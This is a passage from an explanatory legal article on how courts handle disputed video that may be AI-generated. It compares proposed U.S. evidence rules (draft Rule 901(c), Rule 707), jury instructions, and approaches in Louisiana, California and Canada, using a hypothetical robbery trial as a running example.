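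Delfino also discusses other writers' proposals to give jurors a list of clues, such as odd lighting, signs of editing or a person who doesn't blink. She expects such a list to become obsolete, though she thinks some guidance may be justified in the short term. Like a generic warning, the list would remind jurors that fakes exist, but it would also prompt them to look for flaws, which compressed security footage has whether or not anyone altered it. The better generators now leave few of those flaws, so the list could make jurors doubt real security footage and trust a well-made fake.

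### What the Colorado report recommends

The Visual Evidence Lab's report, whose 20 contributors included judges, lawyers, psychologists and forensic specialists, who met in April 2025, recommends research-based jury instructions on video. It cites decisions from New Jersey and Connecticut that required instructions on eyewitness testimony. Because existing instructions on eyewitnesses and on video have had mixed results, according to the report, it recommends that researchers first write a rubric for judging video and then run experiments on which problems instructions can reduce. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's announcement (2025), the report also calls for specialized training to help judges and jurors evaluate AI-enhanced and AI-generated footage.

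Much of what the rubric would cover has nothing to do with fakes. According to the report, slow motion makes an action look more deliberate, and people judge a police officer differently when they see the same incident through a body camera instead of a dashboard camera. Telling jurors this would not suggest that anyone had fabricated the video, so it should not work as a generic warning about deepfakes. But the rubric is supposed to be balanced and to mention alternative readings, and jurors who learn many ways to misread a video may come to trust all video less instead of getting better at judging which videos to trust. Most jurors who heard eyewitness experts became more sceptical of eyewitnesses in this way.

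A section on AI would be riskier, because telling jurors in every case that AI can now produce convincing video would lend the judge's much greater authority to the defence lawyer's general argument. The judge could avoid this by giving the instruction only when a party has offered evidence of fabrication, or by not mentioning AI and telling jurors to decide whether a recording is genuine from the evidence in the trial, including how the file was collected and who had access to it.

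The report also wants research on how jurors should review video while they deliberate, when they may replay a disputed clip many times.

Experiments on these instructions need both a real video and a fake one. Suppose an instruction lowers the share of mock jurors who believe a fake video from 70 to 40 percent. If it also lowers belief in the real video from 90 to 60 percent, it has only made jurors more suspicious of video in general. A good instruction would keep belief in the real video close to 90 percent. No instruction on deepfakes has yet passed such a test.

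## Proposed rules for disputed video

Several proposed changes to the rules of evidence would alter what each side must show before a jury sees a disputed recording. Jury instructions come later, after jurors have watched the video or heard a lawyer attack it.

Two versions of the robbery trial show the differences. In one, the defence makes a bare claim, arguing only that AI can now fake any video. In the other, it supports its claim with a witness who will testify that a man with a grudge against the defendant boasted of putting the defendant's face into the shop's footage. She may be truthful, mistaken or lying. Under the current Rule 901(a), the judge would admit the video in both versions, because a reasonable juror who believed the shop's manager could find it genuine.

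### Grimm and Grossman's balancing test

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, proposed adding a Rule 901(c) for electronic evidence that a party calls fake. The challenger would have to show the judge that a jury could reasonably find that someone altered or fabricated the evidence with AI. The party offering it would then have to show that its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger. Rule 403, by contrast, favours admission and puts the burden on the party seeking to exclude the evidence.

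An unsupported claim of fakery would give the judge no basis for doubting the shop video, so it would be admitted as it is today. If the claim were supported, the prosecutor would have to satisfy the balancing test. The video's value as proof depends on how likely it is to be genuine, but the proposal sets no minimum likelihood, so two careful judges who both put it at 40 percent could rule differently. If the judge admitted the video, jurors would also hear about the boast. Otherwise, they would decide the case on the clerk's testimony and any other evidence the prosecutor had.

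The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered several such proposals in 2024 and rejected them all, according to EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*, a critical account from a group that works on electronic evidence. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, said the subject needed further development. The committee then worked on its own draft.

### The committee's draft Rule 901(c)

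The working draft from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules replaces the balancing test with a rule that considers only whether the item is authentic. A party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item must "present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If the party does so, the judge may admit the item only if the side offering it shows that it is "more likely than not authentic". The challenger must also give reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge excuses the delay.

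An earlier draft from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) set the same two burdens, but its explanatory note described audio and video altered with any kind of AI. The 2026 draft also covers documents and photographs, though only if the alleged forger used generative AI. Capra told the members that other fakes are much easier to detect.

A bare claim that the video is fake would not add to what the prosecutor must do now. If the claim had support, the judge would examine the question and the prosecutor would need stronger evidence. Testimony from someone who recognizes the defendant on screen would ordinarily not be enough, because that witness could honestly mistake a fake for a real video. The manager's account of copying the file and a match with the footage still on the recorder would be stronger evidence. If the judge put the chance that the video is genuine at 40 percent,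 jurors would not see it, although they could under the present rule. At 55 percent, they would see it and also hear about the boast.

It is unclear how hard it would be for the challenger to make the initial showing. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, suggested in May 2026 that a defendant might do so by swearing that he is not the person in the video. Capra replied that the trial judge would still have to find such evidence sufficient. If the robbery defendant swears that he was at home, his statement could be true either because the robber looks like him or because the video is fake. The clearer the face on the video, the less plausible a look-alike becomes, and the more a sworn denial points to fabrication. If denials are enough, they will therefore work best against the clearest videos, and a guilty defendant could force a hearing by lying under oath.

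The draft also does not specify whether a score from detection software would be enough. If so, a defendant could obtain many scores and submit only the most helpful one.

### What the committee decided in 2026

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to propose the rule for now. Its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) listed the draft, which the committee had worked on at six meetings, as prepared but not approved. On May 7 the members disagreed about whether to publish it for comment. They took no vote and agreed to hear from AI specialists and trial lawyers at their autumn meeting. The committee's report to its parent body, the Standing Committee, said an amendment was not warranted "at least for now" because courts had faced so few possible deepfakes.

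That judgment rests partly on the survey in which 15 of 931 federal judges reported a deepfake challenge. About 45 percent of the judges who received the survey responded. Among those who had never faced a challenge, 82 percent would require some initial showing before considering a claim of fabrication, as the draft does, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended. According to Starling Lab, only five of the 15 judges who had faced a challenge thought rule changes were worth considering. Judges might worry less once they have handled a challenge, but the result could also be chance. If half of all such judges favoured change, a group of 15 would still include five or fewer supporters about one time in seven.

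The autumn meeting was scheduled for October 15 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the entire project on AI evidence. The draft has no legal force, but a judge who finds its reasoning persuasive could borrow the idea of an initial showing when managing a case.

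A federal evidence rule has to pass through public comment, the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress. Judge Furman told committee members that even if they published the draft in summer 2026, it could not take effect before December 2028. If they published it in summer 2027, the earliest date would be December 2029. The committee's strategy is to keep a finished text ready for rapid use, which UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* traces back to 2025. This saves drafting time but does not shorten the two years or more that follow publication.

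A separate proposal, now open for comment, would add the more-likely-than-not standard to Rule 104(a), which covers questions that judges decide themselves, and remove conditional relevance from Rule 104(b). It would not change the wording of Rule 901(a), so the prosecutor could still authenticate the shop video as she does now.

### A judge who decides alone

Delfino's 2023 proposal would require the prosecutor to authenticate a video to the judge, without requiring anything from the defence first. The ordinary standard for questions that judges decide alone is whether the claim is more likely true than not. If the judge found the video genuine, jurors would have to accept that finding and lawyers could not dispute it.

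After a bare claim, the robbery jurors would see the video and hear nothing about AI. The result would be the same after a supported claim if the judge put the chance that the video is genuine at 55 percent. The witness could not tell them about the boast, and they would have to accept the video as genuine even though the judge thought this only slightly more likely than not. This is a serious objection in a criminal trial, because the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and the video may be most of her case.

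The proposal prevents a party from making jurors doubt a real video by falsely claiming it is AI-generated, more thoroughly than any other rule discussed here. But it also prevents a defendant from telling jurors that a video is fake if the judge wrongly disbelieved that claim.

### Hearings under the existing rules

*Deepfakes in Court*, a Legal Forum article by Grimm, Grossman and others, describes how judges can handle disputed video without waiting for a rule amendment. A judge who learns of a dispute early can schedule the exchange of files and expert reports, hold a pretrial hearing, and then decide whether to exclude the recording under Rule 403. The prosecutor needs to make only the usual showing under Rule 901(a), while the defence must show that the danger of misleading jurors substantially outweighs the video's value as evidence.

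The judge would easily admit the shop video if no evidence supported the claim that it was fake. If some evidence did, the judge might exclude the video because a fake could go on influencing jurors. But the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Ballou v. Henri Studios* (1981) that a judge applying Rule 403 must assess what evidence would prove if true, without discounting it because its source seems untrustworthy. By that reasoning, the judge would have to assume that the shop video was genuine, and a genuine video of the robbery would be such strong evidence that judges would hardly ever exclude it under Rule 403. A hearing would still be useful because both sides would learn before trial how strong the evidence of fabrication is.

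The table compares the approaches as they would apply to the shop video.

| Approach | What the defence must show | What the prosecutor must show | What jurors hear about a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present Rule 901(a) | Nothing | A juror could reasonably find the video genuine | Arguments with a basis in the evidence |
| Grimm and Grossman | A jury could reasonably find AI fabrication or alteration | Value as proof outweighs prejudicial effect | The dispute, if the judge admits the video |
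| Committee's draft | A jury could reasonably find fabrication by generative AI | More likely than not authentic | The dispute, if the judge admits the video |
| Delfino (2023) | Nothing | The judge must find it authentic | Nothing |
| Hearing under Rule 403 | Danger substantially outweighs value | A juror could reasonably find the video genuine | The dispute, if the judge admits the video |

Under the two rules that require a showing from the defence, the prosecutor would ordinarily have to meet only today's low standard if the defence failed to make that showing.

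### Why Rule 707 does not cover deepfakes

The committee's other AI proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that everyone agrees a machine produced. Suppose a police officer who doesn't know how facial recognition software works runs the robber's face through it, and it returns the defendant's name. If a human expert gave the same opinion, Rule 702 would require the prosecutor to show that the expert's methods were reliable, but that rule does not clearly apply to the officer's printout.

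Under the revised Rule 707, the prosecutor would have to show that the output will help the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. She would ordinarily need an expert to explain this to the judge, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies. She would also have to give notice. Because she could still offer the output at trial without the expert, the committee's note recommends that judges consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong.

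Rule 707 would not apply to the shop video because the prosecutor says that a camera recorded it. Before using the rule, the judge would have to decide that AI produced the video, which is what the parties dispute. Reliability would also be the wrong test, because a face-swapping program may work perfectly and make an innocent man appear to be holding the knife.

Rule 707 could still matter in a deepfake dispute. If the defence offered a detector's score through someone who had only uploaded the clip, the score would be AI output offered without an expert. Most current detectors would have difficulty meeting the rule's standard on footage from new generators. If a detective openly used AI to sharpen the robber's face and nobody explained how the software had filled in the jaw, the rule would probably apply to the sharpened picture too.

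The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) described Rule 707 as the proposal the committee preferred to a deepfake rule. The committee published it for comment in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the original phrase "machine-generated" would cover too much, and others feared the rule would let parties introduce AI opinions without an expert the other side could cross-examine.

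The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 but did not advance it, and the new version would need another round of comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The autumn discussion covered the need for both rules. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, listed questions about whether either rule was necessary and how both could stay workable as the technology changes.

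### Louisiana, California and Canada

Louisiana has put a duty on lawyers instead of changing the test for admitting evidence. Act 250, in force since August 2025, amended the state's Code of Civil Procedure to require lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. A lawyer who knew or should have known that evidence was false or artificially manipulated violates the code by offering it without disclosing this.

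Because the duty is in the civil code, it would not apply to the robbery prosecution. If the clerk sued the robber for her injuries, her lawyer would have to ask the manager how he obtained the file. Asking takes little effort and would catch some clients who hand over fakes. But jurors would hear the same things they hear now, and the law would not restrain a lawyer who falsely called a genuine video fake, because the duty covers only lawyers who offer evidence.

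In California, Senate Bill 11 would have given the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, until January 2027 to review AI's effect on evidence and develop any rules needed to assess claims of fabrication. It would also have required warnings to consumers of AI products. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, about a month after Judge Kolakowski dismissed the *Mendones* case using powers she already had. Other states have looked to the federal drafts. The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists a January 2025 discussion of state versions of Rules 707 and 901.

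In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council released guidelines that Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, describes as an update to help federal judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes. The guidelines are not binding and create no new test. According to Lee, the Council advises judges not to accept a claim of fabrication merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it out of hand. The challenger should have something to support the claim, such as unexplained edits, a missing original, gaps in the file's history or someone's motive to fabricate the evidence.

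The guidance cites two Ontario decisions from 2025. In *R. v. Medow* the court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. In *R. v. Cheng* the court agreed that it should weigh electronic exhibits carefully because manipulation was possible.

Judges should also ask who is vouching for a recording. A witness who can say no more than "I received this video from another person" shows only that the file exists. The shop's manager would be a much better witness because he can describe the recorder and how he copied the file. Storage logs can show that nobody changed the file after the recorder saved it, but not that the recorded scene was real. The Council treats commercial detectors as an aid to screening and expects a party that relies on one to have an expert explain its method and error rates.

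In the robbery trial, a Canadian judge following this guidance would probably admit the video after either kind of claim. If the defence made the supported claim, jurors would hear about the grudge and the boast before deciding how much weight to give the video, but if it made the bare claim, it would have little to tell them.

Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee had draft rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in civil cases and expected to release the text in November.

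### Arguing without evidence

Unlike Delfino's proposal, the committee's drafts do not directly bar a lawyer from telling jurors that a real video might be fake. The note to draft Rule 901(c) mentions the liar's dividend but leaves it to existing law. A judge can already exclude general evidence about how easy faking is. In *United States v. Peterson*, the judge stopped the defence from showing jurors how easy it is to fake a text message. The defence had no evidence connecting the demonstration to the messages in the case, and in 2019 a federal appeals court agreed that it would only have confused the jurors.

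Judges can also control what lawyers say in argument. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a New York civil case, the defendant's lawyer told jurors without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The judge threw out the judgment in the defendant's favor. The American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, forbid lawyers to allude at trial to matters that admissible evidence will not support.

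The prosecutor in the robbery trial cannot use the remedy in *Lee v. City of Troy*, because she cannot get a second trial after an acquittal. She has to stop the argument in advance, and the sensible way is to ask the judge before trial to bar the defence from suggesting that AI made the video unless it first shows the judge some evidence for the claim. If she waits until the closing speech to object, jurors will already have heard the claim, and an instruction to disregard it may not work.

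Such an order would not remove all doubt. The defence may still argue that the robber is someone else, and it can usually point out that the prosecutor never had the video tested. That is a fair comment on missing evidence, and it encourages jurors to wonder why a video would need testing, even if the defence never says "deepfake". The prosecutor can address this by having the manager explain where the file came from, whether or not the defence has raised the issue.

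### The case for waiting and the case for acting

The Justice Department opposes publishing draft Rule 901(c). Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that courts have handled edited photographs for years, and that a special rule would delay trials, force prosecutors to hire experts routinely and encourage parties to claim fabrication. She expected judges to excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, so a defendant could raise the claim in the middle of a trial. Another member argued that offering a fake is already a crime and that the committee should wait for real examples.

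Supporters of the draft reject the old comparison between AI fakes and forged signatures. Judge Furman said that generative AI makes fakes easy to produce and hard to detect, and that a recording of a defendant doing something has an outsized effect on jurors. Capra added that judges, unlike jurors, will gain experience from seeing many disputes. The Federal Public Defender, whose office represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, wanted the committee to publish the draft.

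The prosecutors oppose the draft and the defenders support it, which suggests that both expect it to help defendants. One member thought it would help the government instead, because prosecutors would get notice and defendants would face an initial hurdle. If a sworn denial is enough to clear that hurdle, the Justice Department is probably right about the burden on prosecutors. If judges require evidence like the boast, few defendants will get a hearing, and the rule will mainly help people with a real reason to suspect a fake. The committee could settle much of this by stating in its note whether a denial alone is enough.

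The small number of reported challenges supports waiting, though it does not prove that the rules have worked. According to Brinsa, the fabricated recordings in the Texas case led to an indictment, which the government later had dismissed without explanation on the docket. Brinsa found nothing in the public record to suggest that a forensic examination had caught the fabrication. The committee learned of the case because one judge mentioned it in the survey. No version of Rule 901(c) would have prevented the indictment, because the rule applies to evidence at trial. Mach (2026) reports in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* that Canadian lawyers expect courts to see more fakes and more false accusations of fakery.

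Capra gave a better argument for acting, one that does not depend on how common deepfakes are. He described a New York appeals court that excluded a video as a possible deepfake. A dissent objected that the majority had made the party offering the video prove it was not fake. He also described a federal court in Virginia that held a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. He said draft Rule 901(c) would change both results. In New York, the challenger would have needed evidence first, and in Virginia, the party offering the video would have had to persuade the judge. If courts already disagree this much about who must prove what, a rule could make the outcome depend less on the judge.

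The drafters also assume that judges are better gatekeepers than juries. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, the federal rules rest on an unstated premise that the people who decide authenticity can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. If judges cannot, software may not make up for it. Grossman is helping to build a free tool for courts in which several detection algorithms vote on whether an item is AI-generated. *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026) reported that both times Grossman tried the tool on real cases, the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful.

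*Deepest Fakes*, the 2026 article by Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, deals with the extreme case of fakes that leave no detectable trace. Shapiro raised a similar problem with the committee, asking how a challenger could make the initial showing if nobody can detect the fabrication. Capra answered that other signs could be enough, such as the device an item came from. In the robbery trial, the boast and a recorder whose footage differs from the file in court are both signs of this kind.

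The assumption is too strong for many current disputes, including the one over the shop video if the original recording survives. It is closer to the truth for a clip that reached the police through several messaging apps. An innocent defendant who doesn't know who made such a clip could fail the initial showing, and jurors would then see the fake under the present low standard. Requiring evidence from the challenger protects prosecutors from empty claims, but it puts people framed by a skilled forger at a disadvantage.

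Undetectable fakes also weaken the case for relying on a judge's experience. If the file contains no clues, the dispute is about whether to believe the manager or the woman who heard the boast, and juries ordinarily decide which witnesses to believe. The judge's one remaining advantage is that she can exclude a probable fake before any juror watches it. That advantage is substantial, given how many people relied on the fabricated bribery confession after accepting that it was a deepfake.

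### What the judge's ruling should mean to jurors

At the May meeting, a member asked whether a challenger could still tell the jury that an item was fake after a judge had found it more likely than not authentic. Capra said yes. Judge Furman compared this to disputes over allegedly coerced confessions, in which the judge decides whether to admit the confession but the defendant may still argue to the jury that the police coerced it. Rule 104(e) preserves the same right in general terms, and in *Crane v. Kentucky* (1986) the Supreme Court held that a state could not stop a defendant from telling jurors how the police had obtained his confession.

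This limits what the committee's draft can achieve. It would exclude videos that a judge thinks are probably fake but a reasonable juror could still believe, such as the shop video with a 40 percent chance of being real. When the judge thinks a video is more likely real than fake, the trial would look much as it does today. A judge would nearly always admit a real video with a good history, and a lying defendant who had produced enough evidence to get a hearing could still tell the jury it was fake. The draft therefore mostly protects against fakes, while the limits on baseless argument do more against false deepfake claims.

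It would be a mistake to announce the judge's finding to the jury as well. "More likely than not" may mean 55 percent, but jurors who heard that the court had found the video authentic could take it as close to certain. For a similar reason, the official note to the 2000 version of Rule 702 favours not calling witnesses "experts" in front of jurors, so that the judge does not seem to endorse their opinions. In the robbery trial, the judge could admit the video and let jurors hear the manager and the woman who reported the boast. If the judge told jurors anything, it should be that she had decided only that they may consider the video, and that they must decide whether it is genuine.
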